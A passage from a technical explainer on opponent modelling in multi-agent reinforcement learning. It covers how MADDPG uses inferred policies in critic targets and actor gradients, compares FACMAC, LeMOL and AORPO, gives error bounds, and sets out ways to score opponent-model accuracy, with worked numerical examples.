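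## Using the predictions to train the critic and the actor

MADDPG needs the other agents' policies only to compute the critic's target, so Lowe and colleagues use the inferred policies there. They keep the recorded actions in the actor's gradient, a choice several later papers dispute. The critic's estimate for the current step also has to use recorded actions, because using predicted ones would train the critic to credit one action with the outcome of another.

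### The training loop in order

The main text and appendix of *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* together give this loop:

1. Collect. Each agent $i$ receives $o_i$ and takes the action $\mu_i(o_i)$ plus exploration noise.
2. Store. The learner adds the entry $(x, x', a_1, \dots, a_N, r_1, \dots, r_N)$ to the replay buffer. After every 100 new entries it carries out steps 3 to 6 for each agent in turn, then step 7.
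3. Update the models. For each other agent $j$, agent $i$ takes one gradient step on the inferring-policy loss, using $j$'s newest observations and actions.
4. Compute the approximate critic target. Agent $i$ draws a random batch from the whole buffer and calculates, for each entry,

$$\hat y = r_i + \gamma\, Q'_i\big(x', \hat\mu'^{\,1}_i(o'_1), \dots, \mu'_i(o'_i), \dots, \hat\mu'^{\,N}_i(o'_N)\big).$$

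5. Update the critic, by a gradient step on the squared gap between $Q_i(x, a_1, \dots, a_N)$ and $\hat y$. All the actions in $Q_i$ are recorded ones.
6. Update the actor, by a step up the critic's estimate. Agent $i$'s own action comes from its current policy, and the others' actions come from the batch.
7. Update the target networks. Once every agent has finished, the copies of the actors, the critics and the inferring policies each move a small step towards the trained networks.

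Lowe and colleagues specify that the model's gradient step comes before the critic's. The order makes no difference within one round, because the target in step 4 uses the copy $\hat\mu'$, which doesn't change until step 7. If the model copies use the same $\tau = 0.01$ as the other networks, they lag the trained models by about 100 updates on average, or 10,000 time steps. The true target actors in standard MADDPG lag by the same amount, so this delay is not a reason to avoid models.

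The printed equation for $\hat y$ omits the primes on the next observations, as the printed standard target does. An implementer who follows it literally evaluates the next state with actions chosen for the current one. *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic with Generative Cooperative Policy Network* (2018) restates the method with the inferring policies applied to the next observations, and Tilbury, Christianos and Albrecht (2023), in *Revisiting the Gumbel-Softmax in MADDPG*, print the standard target with next observations. The bug is easy to miss in the speaker–listener task because the speaker observes only the goal colour, which stays the same for the whole episode, so the listener's prediction of the speaker's next symbol is the same either way. The speaker's predictions of the listener would be wrong, because the listener moves.

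### Four ways to fill the next-action slot

Computing the critic target requires a next action for each other agent. The method in step 4 is one of four ways to obtain these actions.

Standard MADDPG uses the other agents' true target policies, which requires their network parameters. The only error comes from the delay in the target copies, and there is some evidence that even long delays do little harm. *3DPG* (Redder, Ramaswamy and Karl, 2022) trained two agents that sent each other their policies and data over an unreliable channel. When transmissions got through in only 1.8% of time slots, the information an agent held was often more than 500 time steps old, and it had a third of the data available in centralised training. The agents still learned decent policies, though more slowly. When transmissions got through in 5% to 37% of slots, they did about as well as agents with instant access,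 or better. Redder and colleagues suggest that older policies may stabilise training as a target network does.

Inferring policies need the other agents' observations and actions but not their parameters. They add the model's own error to the delay.

A third option is to use the next actions recorded in the buffer. This adds one field to each entry and requires neither the other agents' policies nor models of them. However, the critic then evaluates how the other agents behaved when the entry was recorded, the same mistake as in the earlier example of the speaker's outdated symbol. If the other agents do not learn, the recorded actions are exact samples from their policies, and no model can improve on them.

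The critic loss that Zhang and colleagues write for their method, AORPO, includes the next joint action directly, without applying a policy or model to the next state. AORPO's data are more recent than MADDPG's, though, because it trains its critic on short simulated sequences in which the ego agent follows its current policy and the other agents' actions come from recently fitted models or from the agents themselves.

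The last option is to query the other agents directly. In AORPO, the ego agent can send a state to another agent, which returns an action sampled from its policy. This introduces no model error, but it needs a communication channel and an honest partner, so it suits teammates better than rivals. It also requires many messages. Over the 6,250 rounds of updates in the 25,000-episode run considered earlier, one agent would send 6.4 million queries to each other agent, about ten for every action the queried agent takes in play.

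In a cooperative navigation task, Zhang and colleagues compared asking other agents for their actions with predicting those actions from learned models. Their mixed scheme, in which agents ask only where a model is relatively inaccurate, performed as well as asking every time and needed fewer exchanges. Using only the models led to larger accumulated errors and worse performance.

### What a wrong prediction costs

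Suppose the next step is worth 10 if the other agent picks action 1 and 0 if it picks action 2, and that the discount factor is 0.95. The other agent picks action 1 with probability 0.9, so the next step should contribute $0.95 \times 9 = 8.55$ to the critic target. The overly flat model from the previous section gives action 1 a probability of 0.79, which makes the contribution $0.95 \times 7.9 \approx 7.5$, so training would pull the critic about one point too low.

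Suppose we use recorded actions, and half the entries date from a period when the other agent chose at random. So action 1 appears in 70% of all entries, and the average contribution is 6.65.

| Source of the next action | What the ego agent needs | Error | Average contribution in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| True target policy | The other agent's parameters | Delay of the target copy | 8.55 |
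| Inferring policy | The other agent's observations and actions | Model error and delay | 7.5 |
| Recorded next action | One more field in the buffer | Reflects old behaviour | 6.65 |
| Asking the other agent | A channel and an honest answer | Sampling noise only | 8.55 |

An error of one point can change what the ego agent learns. Suppose a second action has the same immediate reward but leads to a situation worth 8 whatever the other agent does, so its contribution is 7.6. Under the true policy the risky action is better, at 8.55, but under the model it is slightly worse, at 7.5. An error that lowered both values equally would not have changed the choice.

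The general bound uses the total variation distance between the other agent's true policy $p$ and the model $q$. Write $f(a)$ for the critic's estimate of the next situation if the other agent takes action $a$, with everything else fixed. Then

$$\Big|\gamma\sum_a p(a) f(a) - \gamma\sum_a q(a) f(a)\Big| \le \gamma\,\big(f_{\max} - f_{\min}\big)\, D_{\mathrm{TV}}(p, q).$$

The bound holds because the total variation distance is the amount of probability that the model has put on the wrong actions, and moving one unit of probability from one action to another changes the average of $f$ by at most the gap between its highest and lowest values. With only two actions, the error always equals the bound, which in the example is $0.95 \times 10 \times 0.11 = 1.045$. With more actions, the error can be smaller. For the speaker's policy $(0.7, 0.2, 0.1)$ and the listener's model $(0.5, 0.3, 0.2)$,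 with the three symbols worth 10, 10 and 0, the error is 0.95 and the bound is 1.9.

Because of the factor $f_{\max} - f_{\min}$, a poor model does little harm where the other agent's action hardly matters. For example, a robot at the far end of a warehouse can be completely unpredictable with little effect on the critic target. The model therefore has to be most accurate where the agents affect each other.

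If the other agents act independently given the state, the distance between the true and modelled distributions over their joint action is at most the sum of the distances for each agent. Suppose the next step is worth 10 only if three other agents all pick action 1, and each does so with probability 0.9. With a discount factor of 0.95, the next step contributes $9.5 \times 0.729 \approx 6.93$. If the models instead give each agent a probability of 0.79, it contributes $9.5 \times 0.493 \approx 4.68$. The gap is 2.24, compared with 1.05 for a single other agent, and the bound is 3.1.

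### Probabilities or samples as input to the critic

For discrete actions, the ego agent can sample one action from the inferring policy and pass it to the critic. Lowe and colleagues instead pass the action log probabilities directly to the critic.

They give no reason, but the method has clear advantages. It evaluates the critic once instead of many times, and its target has no sampling noise. In the example, a sampled action makes the contribution either 9.5 or 0, so under the true policy a single target has a standard deviation of 2.85 around its mean of 8.55. The exact alternative is to evaluate the critic for every action and average the results, which takes five evaluations for one opponent with five actions but far too many for nine such opponents.

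The shortcut gives the right answer only if the critic's output at a mixture of actions equals the average of its outputs at the separate actions. Training doesn't ensure this when the buffer holds only one-hot vectors, which have a 1 for the action taken and 0 elsewhere. Suppose the next step is worth 10 whichever action the other agent picks. The critic has learned to output 10 at $(1, 0)$ and at $(0, 1)$, but it has never received $(0.5, 0.5)$ and may output 0 there. The next step would then contribute 0 to the target instead of 9.5, the correct value after discounting.

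A better model would not help with this. Suppose the critic outputs $10(2q - 1)^2$ when given the probabilities $(q, 1-q)$, which is 10 at both definite actions and 0 at the even mixture. A perfect model of an opponent with $q = 0.9$ then contributes about 6.1, and the model at 0.79 contributes 3.2, when both should contribute 9.5. Both models would give exactly 9.5 if the critic were linear between the two definite actions, but a neural network can take either shape.

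Log probabilities are also on a different scale from one-hot vectors. The probabilities $(0.9, 0.1)$ become $(-0.11, -2.30)$, and the one-hot vector $(1, 0)$ becomes $(0, -\infty)$. If the critic trains on one-hot vectors but receives log probabilities in its target, its inputs mean different things in the two places. One could store every agent's log probabilities with each entry and train the critic on those, so that it would learn about mixtures directly, but an agent with a private policy does not share its probabilities.

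Sampling is the safer default because the critic then receives only the kind of input it trained on. Averaging over 100 similar entries also reduces the standard deviation of the noise from 2.85 to about 0.29, well below the flat model's one-point error. For continuous actions, too, a sample from a well-fitted mixture is a safer input than the mean of a Gaussian.

Taking the model's most likely action also avoids mixtures, but it introduces a bias. Davies, Tian and Wang (2020) do this in the critic target of *Learning to Model Opponent Learning (Student Abstract)*. In the first example, it would give 9.5 instead of the true value of 8.55, even with a perfect model. The bias disappears when the opponent nearly always takes the same action in the same situation.

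The ego agent's own action needs different treatment because the actor's gradient has to pass through it. Tilbury and colleagues describe MADDPG's method as the straight-through version of the Gumbel-softmax estimator. The critic receives a one-hot action in the forward pass, and a smooth approximation replaces it only when the learner computes derivatives. The critic's value is therefore sound, but its slope at a one-hot action points towards mixtures of actions that it never trained on, and the approximation also biases the gradient. Tilbury and colleagues tested four alternatives in nine grid-world tasks, and the best raised returns by up to 55%.

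In *Actor-Attention-Critic for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Iqbal and Sha (2018) use a critic that outputs a value for each action the ego agent could take. A single pass is then enough to average these values exactly over the agent's own policy, without using the critic's slope with respect to the action. The critic still takes the other agents' actions as inputs, which Iqbal and Sha sample.

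### Recorded actions in the actor's gradient

In step 6 of the loop, the critic rates the ego agent's new action together with the actions the other agents took when the entry was recorded, without using the inferring policies. Each rating may be correct, since the critic receives the joint action as input. But the actor receives only its own observation, so it cannot adjust to each recorded action. It learns the action that does best on average against all of them, which is a best reply to the others' past behaviour.

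Suppose the ego agent chooses between a joint manoeuvre that earns 10 if the other agent picks action 1 and 0 otherwise, and a solo move that always earns 7.5. The other agent now picks action 1 with probability 0.9, but it did so in only 70% of the buffer's entries. The manoeuvre is worth 7 against the recorded actions, so the actor shifts towards the solo move, but it is worth 9 against the current policy. The flat model gives action 1 a probability of 0.79, which values the manoeuvre at 7.9 and still correctly favours it over the solo move.

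Relative overgeneralisation occurs when an agent settles on a safe but worse action because the best one fails if its partner does not match it. Iqbal and Sha warn that MADDPG's use of recorded actions can cause this, and their own method samples every agent's action from its current policy. *Correcting Experience Replay for Multi-Agent Communication* (2020) applies the same correction to all the MADDPG variants it tests.

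Redder and colleagues show mathematically that MADDPG's actors settle where the gradient is zero on average over the recorded actions, including the random actions that agents took to explore. If exploration never stops, each agent permanently adapts to randomness that will be absent when the agents are deployed. If exploration dies out, MADDPG has the same long-run properties as a method that uses current policies. Real training runs stop early, however, when the buffer may still contain a lot of old behaviour. Redder and colleagues also question the claim that conditioning on recorded actions removes non-stationarity, arguing that it only smooths it, because a change in another agent's behaviour takes time to show up in the buffer.

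Their experiments gave both agents access to everything and changed only the source of the others' actions in the actor's gradient. In a task where agents spread out to cover landmarks, they saw no significant difference. They then rewarded two agents only to the extent that they faced the same way. When the actions came from the others' current policies, the agents found better behaviour sooner, but the variance between the ten runs was higher.

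The problem is worse in offline learning, where agents train on a fixed dataset and cannot collect more data. *CODA* (Hedman, Tessera and colleagues, 2026) describes how agents trained in MADDPG's way then each learn to respond to their teammates' recorded policies instead of their current ones, and fail to coordinate even with a centralised critic. Adding more varied data doesn't fix this, because the recorded teammates still do not react to what the agent is learning. The problem is milder in ordinary MADDPG because its buffer keeps receiving new behaviour.

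### FACMAC's centralised gradient

The most detailed experiments on this choice come from Peng, Rashid and colleagues (2020), in *FACMAC*. FACMAC trains a cooperative team with a single critic. Each agent has a small network that rates its own action, and a further network combines these ratings into one value for the team. The actors follow what Peng and colleagues call a centralised policy gradient. In the notation used here it is

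$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\left[\nabla_\theta \mu\; \nabla_{\mu} Q\big(x, \mu_1(o_1), \dots, \mu_N(o_N)\big)\right],$$

where $\mu$ stands for all the agents' policies together and $\theta$ for their parameters. Only the observations come from the buffer. Every action comes from a current policy.

Peng and colleagues have two objections to MADDPG's gradient. The recorded actions may be very different from what the others would do now, and each agent improves its own action while assuming that the others' actions stay fixed. The second objection needs qualifying. If each agent has its own network, the chain rule splits the centralised gradient into one part per agent, and agent $i$'s part is

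$$\nabla_{\theta_i}\mu_i(o_i)\;\nabla_{a_i} Q(x, a_1, \dots, a_N)\Big|_{a_k = \mu_k(o_k) \text{ for every } k}.$$

This is MADDPG's gradient with the recorded actions replaced by current ones. Both gradients hold the other agents' actions fixed, so the practical difference is the point at which the learner evaluates the critic's slope. Peng and colleagues note that the two gradients coincide when the team value is a plain sum of the agents' ratings, in which case the slope for one agent does not depend on the others' actions.

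Using the centralised gradient can make a large difference. In a test game, two agents each choose a number, and the reward rises along a narrow path from $(0, 0)$ to $(1, 1)$, with a small punishment everywhere else. MADDPG got stuck at a poor solution within 200,000 time steps, while MADDPG with the centralised gradient reliably found the best one. Peng and colleagues explain that at the origin neither agent gains by changing its number alone.

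A smooth stand-in for the critic makes the mechanism easier to see. Let

$$Q(a_1, a_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}(a_1 + a_2) - 25\,(a_1 - a_2)^2,$$

which rises along the path and falls steeply on both sides. Agent 1's slope is $\tfrac{1}{2} - 50(a_1 - a_2)$. If both agents are on the path, $a_1 = a_2$ and the slope is $\tfrac{1}{2}$, so both move up together. With recorded actions, $a_2$ is replaced by its average in the buffer, and agent 1's slope reaches zero when it is 0.01 ahead of that average. The old actions work like an anchor, and agent 1 can move up only as fast as the contents of the buffer change.

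Peng and colleagues then compared training with and without the centralised gradient in larger tasks, using both MADDPG's critic and FACMAC's factored critic. In the StarCraft II map *2c_vs_64zg*, where two units face 64 enemies, the centralised gradient significantly improved MADDPG and made FACMAC's results more consistent across runs. On the harder map *MMM2*, MADDPG learned nothing useful with or without it, while FACMAC did significantly better with it. When two agents controlled a simulated swimming robot, the centralised gradient made no difference to either method. When ten agents controlled the robot, it helped significantly with the factored critic.

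These results fit those of Redder and colleagues. Current actions help when agents have to match each other's actions closely or when there are many agents, and make little difference otherwise. The critic also has to be good enough for its gradient to be useful. In the path game, FACMAC's standard critic, whose team value can never fall when one agent's rating rises, ended at a poor solution despite the centralised gradient. A version without that restriction found the best solution.

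Using current actions does not solve every case of relative overgeneralisation either. In the example of the joint manoeuvre, suppose the other agent currently picks action 1 only 60% of the time. The manoeuvre is then worth 6 against the current policy, less than the solo move's 7.5, so the ego agent chooses it less often. This gives the other agent less reason to learn action 1.

### Predicted current actions in place of recorded ones

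Both sets of experiments used the agents' true policies. An agent without access to these can compute its own part of the centralised gradient by applying its learned models of the other agents' policies to the observations $o_j$ in the batch. This step uses the trained models and current observations, whereas the critic target uses the target copies and next observations. The models are already in memory, so the only extra computation is one forward pass per opponent.

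Davies and colleagues do something close to this in LeMOL, which adds to MADDPG a recurrent network that tracks how the opponent's policy changes. In the centralised version, the actor's loss still takes the opponent's actions from the buffer. In the decentralised version, the ego agent cannot see the opponent's observations, so its critic receives only its own observation and both agents' actions. This version uses the model's predictions for the opponent's next action in the critic target and its current action in the actor's loss. Davies and colleagues do this so that the policy trains on what both agents would do at their present state of learning.

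LeMOL was tested in Keep-Away, a two-player game in which a defender tries to keep an attacker away from a goal without knowing which of two landmarks it is. Over 15 runs, the decentralised defender did about as well as one trained by centralised MADDPG. With an untrained opponent model it was unstable and performed poorly, so the result depended on the predictions. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of changing the actor's loss, because LeMOL's policy also receives the predicted action as an input. The simpler baseline, MADDPG with an opponent model for the critic alone, lacks both that input and the model of the opponent's learning.

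*Decentralized Multi-Agent Actor-Critic with Generative Inference* (2019) also uses MADDPG's approximate policies in the actor's loss. It first trains the agents centrally with MADDPG's usual updates. When training continues without full information, a generative network fills in the observations an agent is missing, and the approximate policies turn these into actions for the loss.

Training on predicted actions instead of recorded ones carries two risks. If the model of another agent is wrong, the actor learns to respond to behaviour that never occurred, whereas a recorded action was taken at least once. The critic may also rate the joint actions less reliably, because all of the actions may be new to it, not only the ego agent's, and it may never have trained on a similar combination.

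Before choosing between the recorded actions and actions sampled from the inferring policies, an implementer can compute the slope $\nabla_{a_i} Q_i$ with both for each entry in a batch. If the two slopes mostly agree, the recorded actions are good enough and carry less risk. If they often point in opposite directions, either the other agents no longer act as recorded or the models are wrong. The earlier check of the models against the newest buffer entries helps to tell which.

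## Measuring accuracy and how much it matters

A learned model of an opponent's policy can be inaccurate and still train the ego agent well, as happened in the MADDPG paper's test. Developers therefore need to score the model's predictions to see how closely it matches the opponent, and run experiments to see whether a closer match would improve the ego agent's return.

### Scoring the predictions

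In a simulator, the tester can usually read the opponent's policy, so KL divergence is the natural score. At each observation from recent play, the tester computes the opponent's true action distribution $p$ and the model's predicted distribution $q$, then averages $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q)$ over the observations.

When the policy is private, the tester sees only the opponent's actions. The usual score is the average log loss, which is the first term of the fitting loss. Part of this loss comes from the opponent's own randomness, and the tester doesn't know how much. But that part is the same for every model tested on the same data, so the difference between two models' losses estimates the difference between their KL divergences. A useful baseline ignores the observation and gives each action its overall frequency, and an inferring policy that can't beat it has learned nothing useful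 from the observations.

The table gives these and three other scores for four models of the speaker, whose true probabilities for its three symbols are again $(0.7, 0.2, 0.1)$.

| Model of the speaker | KL divergence | Log loss | Brier score | Top guess right | Sampled guess wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect: (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) | 0 | 0.80 | 0.46 | 70% | 46% |
| Too flat: (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | 0.085 | 0.89 | 0.52 | 70% | 57% |
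| Overconfident: (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) | 0.59 | 1.40 | 0.58 | 70% | 31% |
| Uniform: one third each | 0.30 | 1.10 | 0.67 | 33% | 67% |

The share of correct top guesses is easy to explain, but it is the same for the first three models because they all rank the same symbol first. The last column shows how often a guess drawn from the model's distribution is wrong. The overconfident model scores better than the perfect one on this measure, because guesses drawn from a perfect model of a random opponent are often wrong.

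The Brier score adds up the squared gaps between the predicted probabilities and what happened, counting 1 for the action taken and 0 for the others. It penalises overconfidence less than log loss does. For a single yes-or-no event, the Brier score uses only one squared gap, so a constant prediction of 0.5 scores 0.25. In *Beyond Successful Play* (2026), a study of opponent modelling by large language models, fine-tuning one model to predict an opponent's actions improved its Brier score on unfamiliar data from 0.348, which is worse than that baseline, to 0.228, which is slightly better. A standard decision-tree method with the same inputs scored about 0.219.

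Calibration is a separate property. A model is calibrated if, among all the cases where it gave an action a probability near 0.9, the opponent took that action about 90% of the time. The overconfident model fails this check because it gives the first symbol a probability of 0.98, while the speaker emits that symbol 70% of the time. A calibrated model can still be useless. If there are three equally likely goals and the speaker has learned its code, a model that always gives each symbol a probability of one third is perfectly calibrated but provides no information about the speaker's next symbol. Calibration therefore needs to be read alongside log loss. Measuring it also requires enough data. With 100 predictions near 0.9, the observed share has a standard error of 0.03, so a share of 87% is within the expected sampling error.

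### Testing on fresh play

The replay buffer is a poor test set. Its entries include exploration noise, many of them date from older policies, and the model may already have trained on them. The newest entries are better if the learner scores the model on them before the gradient step, but they still contain the noise. A clean test requires freezing all the networks, switching off exploration, playing new episodes and scoring the model on them. The test should also use the ego agent's latest policy, because a change in its behaviour takes the opponent into situations that the buffer may not cover.

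The number of episodes needed depends on how small a difference you need to detect. The too-flat model's loss is 0.085 above the perfect model's. With 100 independent predictions, the standard error of that difference is about 0.04, so the test would only just detect it. With 1,000 predictions, it is about 0.012. But steps within one episode resemble each other, so it is safer to average the loss over each episode and calculate the standard error across episodes.

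*Beyond Successful Play* shows why recorded and live results can be hard to compare. Two language models predicted the opponent's actions with 59.7% and 63.9% accuracy on recorded data, and their action accuracies in live play were 33.4% and 37.0%. The two tests scored different things, so the gap doesn't measure how much accuracy fell in live play. A fair comparison has to use the same score in both settings.

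Accuracy can also vary within an episode. In *N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2024), agents meet newly sampled teammates in every episode and have to work out how they behave. The paper tracks the probability that the model assigns to each teammate's actual action during the episode. Predictions improve as the agent gathers more data about its teammates, so an average over whole episodes would hide poor predictions in the opening steps. Any score also applies only to the policy the opponent had during the test, so the tester has to repeat the test while the opponent is still learning.

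### MADDPG's own test

*Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* includes one direct test of inferring policies, on the speaker–listener task. Lowe and colleagues trained one version of MADDPG with the agents' true policies and another in which each agent learned a model of the other's policy. They set the entropy weight $\lambda$ to 0.001 and kept the other settings from their main experiments, which used ten random seeds for this task. They plotted the reward during training and the KL divergence between each learned model and the true policy.

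The learned models did not fit perfectly. The speaker's model of the listener had a "fairly large" KL divergence from the listener's true policy. The agents still reached the same success rate as with the true policies, and they did not take much longer to learn. Lowe and colleagues give numbers for the fit only in plots and do not state the direction of the divergence, so it is hard to compare their result with a KL figure from another experiment.

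The experiment shows that at least one task does not require exact knowledge of the other agent's policy, but its success measure is coarse. Lowe and colleagues define the success rate in this task as the share of training runs in which the agents learn the correct behaviour. Even if all ten runs with learned models succeeded, the true failure rate could still be as high as 26% at the usual 95% confidence level. The measure might also miss a smaller loss of quality, because agents that have learned the right behaviour still sometimes stop just short of the landmark. Lowe and colleagues' table of average distances and landmarks reached omits the version with learned models.

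The task is also easy for opponent modelling. The speaker observes only the goal colour, so the listener's model of the speaker needs to learn only three cases. Each of the two agents models only one other, so the test cannot show how errors add up across several opponents. The agents share a reward, so neither gains by being unpredictable. A competitive task would be a harder test, because an opponent may change its policy precisely where the ego agent has learned to predict it.

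Most importantly, the experiment lacks a comparison with a deliberately bad model, such as a uniform distribution. Success with that model would show that the task tolerates almost any prediction, while failure would show that the imperfect models contained the information that mattered. The results Lowe and colleagues report are consistent with either outcome.

### Why a poor model might do no harm

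One possible explanation is that the listener's next move has little effect on the speaker's return. The total variation bound on the critic target's error is proportional to the range of values across the opponent's actions. In the earlier example, a wrong symbol lowered the value of the listener's next situation from $-4$ to $-7$, a range of 3. Suppose the listener's best and worst moves differ in value by only 0.5, because it can correct a bad step on the next one. With a total variation distance of 0.4, the error in the speaker's target is then at most $0.95 \times 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.19$. The same distance in the listener's model of the speaker could cause an error of $0.95 \times 3 \times 0.4 = 1.14$. This explanation is consistent with the MADDPG test, where the poorly fitting model was the speaker's model of the listener.

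Errors that change the values of all the speaker's symbols equally would also do no harm, because the actor would still favour the same symbol.

Another explanation is that the speaker's critic learns to give little weight to the listener's action. The critic also receives the listener's observation, and once the listener has learned to follow the code, the symbol it heard and the landmark positions largely determine where it goes. The critic can then estimate the return mostly from the observation, so errors in the predicted action have little effect on the target. In principle, the critic could also learn to interpret the model's outputs despite their errors, but in MADDPG it trains on recorded actions and receives the model's outputs only when computing a target.

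A simulator can separate these explanations. The test first feeds each possible listener action into the speaker's critic and records the range of its estimates. It then restarts the simulator from the same state for each action, forces that action once, and lets the current policies play on to measure the actual returns. If neither the estimates nor the returns differ much, the action is unimportant. If only the returns differ, the critic has learned to ignore its action input, which may be a fault worth fixing. If both differ, the harmless errors must either occur in situations where the range is small or affect the speaker's choices about equally.

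In Keep-Away, Davies and colleagues compared opponent models that were learned, untrained or perfectly accurate. More accurate models led to better performance, especially in decentralised training, where the critic cannot see the attacker's observations. This fits the idea that access to those observations can compensate for a poor model. However, the defender's policy also receives the model's predictions, so the critic may not account for the whole effect.

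### A bound on the return

Zhang and colleagues derive a bound that links the errors of opponent models to the ego agent's return. It concerns the simulated sequences, or rollouts, on which their method AORPO partly trains the ego agent. Each rollout starts from a real state in the buffer and runs for $k$ steps, with a learned model of the environment supplying the next states. The bound limits the difference between the ego agent's return in the real environment, $\eta_i$, and its return when rollouts replace part of the real experience, $\eta_i^{\text{branch}}$:

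$$\left|\eta_i - \eta_i^{\text{branch}}\right| \le 2r_{\max}\left[k\epsilon'_m + (k+1)\sum_{j\neq i}\hat\epsilon_j + \gamma^{k+1}\Big(\epsilon_i + \sum_{j\neq i}\epsilon_j\Big) + \frac{\gamma^{k+1}\big(\epsilon_i + \sum_{j\neq i}\epsilon_j\big)}{1-\gamma}\right].$$

The constant $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward in a single step. Each $\epsilon$ is a total variation distance.

| Symbol | What it measures | Effect of a longer rollout |
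|---|---|---|
| $\epsilon'_m$ | Error of the learned environment model under the current policies | Its term grows |
| $\hat\epsilon_j$ | Error of the model of opponent $j$, in the state where it is worst | Its term grows |
| $\epsilon_i$, $\epsilon_j$ | Change in each agent's policy since it generated the data, in the state where it is largest | Their terms shrink |

The factor $k+1$ is the number of actions in the longest rollout at which the model can differ from the opponent. If the model's and the opponent's actions are drawn so that they agree as often as possible, they differ with probability at most $\hat\epsilon_j$ at each step. After $t$ steps, the simulated state therefore differs from the real one with probability at most $t\hat\epsilon_j$, and the next action adds another $\hat\epsilon_j$. The longest rollout has $t = k$, which gives $(k+1)\hat\epsilon_j$. Errors for several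 opponents add up. The factor $2r_{\max}$ is the largest possible difference between the real and simulated rewards, since one can be $r_{\max}$ and the other $-r_{\max}$.

Suppose a rollout lasts five steps, the maximum reward is 1, and the ego agent has two opponents whose models have errors of 0.05 and 0.20. The opponent-model term is

$$2 \times 1 \times 6 \times (0.05 + 0.20) = 3.0 .$$

The less accurate model accounts for 2.4 of this. If the ego agent uses that model for only the first step and asks the real opponent for its actions after that, the term becomes

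$$2 \times 1 \times (6 \times 0.05 + 2 \times 0.20) = 1.4 .$$

With $\gamma = 0.95$ and five-step rollouts, the policy-change terms add 30.9 times the total policy change to the bound, so a total change of 0.1 contributes 3.1. Lengthening the rollout reduces this contribution but increases the model terms. In this example, assuming a perfect environment model, a sixth step would lower the bound only if the policies had changed by more than about 0.32 in total. Long rollouts therefore make sense when the models' errors are small compared with how much the agents' policies have changed.

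### The rule for rollout lengths

AORPO limits its reliance on each opponent model with the rule

$$n^j = \left\lfloor k\,\frac{\min_{j'}\hat\epsilon_{j'}}{\hat\epsilon_j}\right\rfloor ,$$

where the brackets mean rounding down and $n^j$ is the number of steps before the ego agent starts querying opponent $j$ directly. In the example, the worse model runs for $\lfloor 5 \times 0.05/0.20 \rfloor = \lfloor 1.25 \rfloor = 1$ step.

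The rule is meant to stop a bad model from contributing more accumulated error than the best one. It keeps the product $n^j\hat\epsilon_j$ at or below $k\min_{j'}\hat\epsilon_{j'}$, which is 0.25 here, and the product for the worse model is 0.20. The bound includes one more action for each model, which raises the contributions to 0.40 for the worse model and 0.30 for the better one. The rule therefore balances the models' errors only approximately when rollouts are short.

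Since the rule depends on the ratio of the errors, it doesn't detect when all the models are bad. Two models with errors of 0.5 each would both run for all five steps. To prevent this, a developer would need a separate limit on the rollout length or a test of whether the best model is good enough to use.

For discrete actions, Zhang and colleagues measure error as the share of wrong guesses when sampling from the model, as in the last column of the first table. This adds a further problem, because it counts an opponent's own randomness as model error. Suppose the model of an almost deterministic opponent guesses wrong 2% of the time, while a perfect model of the speaker guesses wrong 46% of the time. The rule gives the speaker's model $\lfloor 5 \times 0.02/0.46 \rfloor = 0$ steps, so the ego agent queries the speaker every time despite having a perfect model of it. Estimating the excess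 log loss over the best available model would avoid some of these unnecessary queries, but would not give a total variation distance either.

### Compounding error and queries

Zhang and colleagues tested the rule by measuring how far simulated sequences drift from real ones. They take a real sequence of $h$ states, simulate another from the same starting state, and average the squared distances between matching states. They call this average the compounding error. As mentioned earlier, the mixed scheme had a lower error than using only the models in cooperative navigation. This generally held with opponent models of varying quality, both in that task and in physical deception, where two agents try to hide a target from a third.

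In the running example, asking both opponents at every step takes ten queries per rollout, while the rule takes four, all to the opponent whose model is less accurate. For a batch of 1,024 rollouts, the size Zhang and colleagues use, that is 4,096 queries instead of 10,240.

Querying real opponents during simulation adds interactions that the models are meant to avoid, but Zhang and colleagues argue that the ego agent learns fast enough to make up for them. In cooperative scheduling, where a leader tells two other agents which landmarks to visit, AORPO needed fewer interactions between agents to match the performance of the algorithms without simulated rollouts, even counting the queries. In competitive tasks, the ego agent queries only its teammates and uses its models of the rivals for the whole rollout. The queries therefore don't protect against a bad model of a rival, which is often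 the hardest agent to model.

Lower compounding error did not always mean better learning. Zhang and colleagues compared the usual order, in which the model acts first and the real opponent later, with the reverse. The reverse order should drift less, because an early mistake affects every later state. In the example above, using the worse model for the first step instead of the last adds up to $1 \times 4 \times 0.20 = 0.8$ to the state distance summed over the rollout. In the cooperative communication task, the reverse order did drift less in rollouts of more than 15 steps, and the two orders drifted nearly equally in shorter ones. But the ego agent needed fewer samples to learn when the model acted first, at rollout lengths of both 10 and 20.

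Zhang and colleagues suggest that the simulated states late in a rollout are already unrealistic, and that an opponent model is likely to choose unrealistic actions in them too. A real opponent at least shows the ego agent how it would respond to such a state. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test it separately. The result is a reason not to choose a method by its compounding error alone.

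### Why the bound is loose

The opponent-model term of 3.0 is larger than any possible error, so its size is not evidence of a serious problem. The proof uses a normalised return, which is the usual discounted sum multiplied by $1-\gamma$. If every reward lies between $-1$ and $1$, so does the normalised return, and two returns can differ by at most 2. The 1.4 from the adaptive rule is below this limit, but if rewards lie between 0 and 1, the largest possible difference is 1 and neither figure is informative.

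The bound is too large partly because it adds probabilities until their sum passes 1. In the example, the two models have a combined error of 0.25 per step, so the bound on the probability that the sequences differ reaches 1.5 after five steps. Capping it at 1 and using the correct probability for each earlier step lowers the opponent-model term from 3.0 to about 1.85. This is still close to the largest possible difference, so these corrections alone do not make the bound useful.

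The bound's remaining looseness comes from worst-case assumptions. It uses each model's error in the state where that error is largest, even if the agents almost never go there. It assumes that a sequence never returns once it has diverged, though a listener that takes one wrong step can usually correct it. It also assumes that each difference in state or action changes the reward by the largest possible amount. For example, a model that is often wrong about which of two equivalent routes a robot takes would add a large error to the bound but cause almost no error in the return.

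In practice, Zhang and colleagues measure the average error on a held-out set of recent samples. This average can be far below the worst-state error, so substituting it into the formula does not give a guarantee. The bound is more useful as a guide to design, because it shows which errors accumulate and why a less accurate model should run for fewer steps. Experiments are needed to determine whether the resulting rule helps.

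### Errors in decisive states

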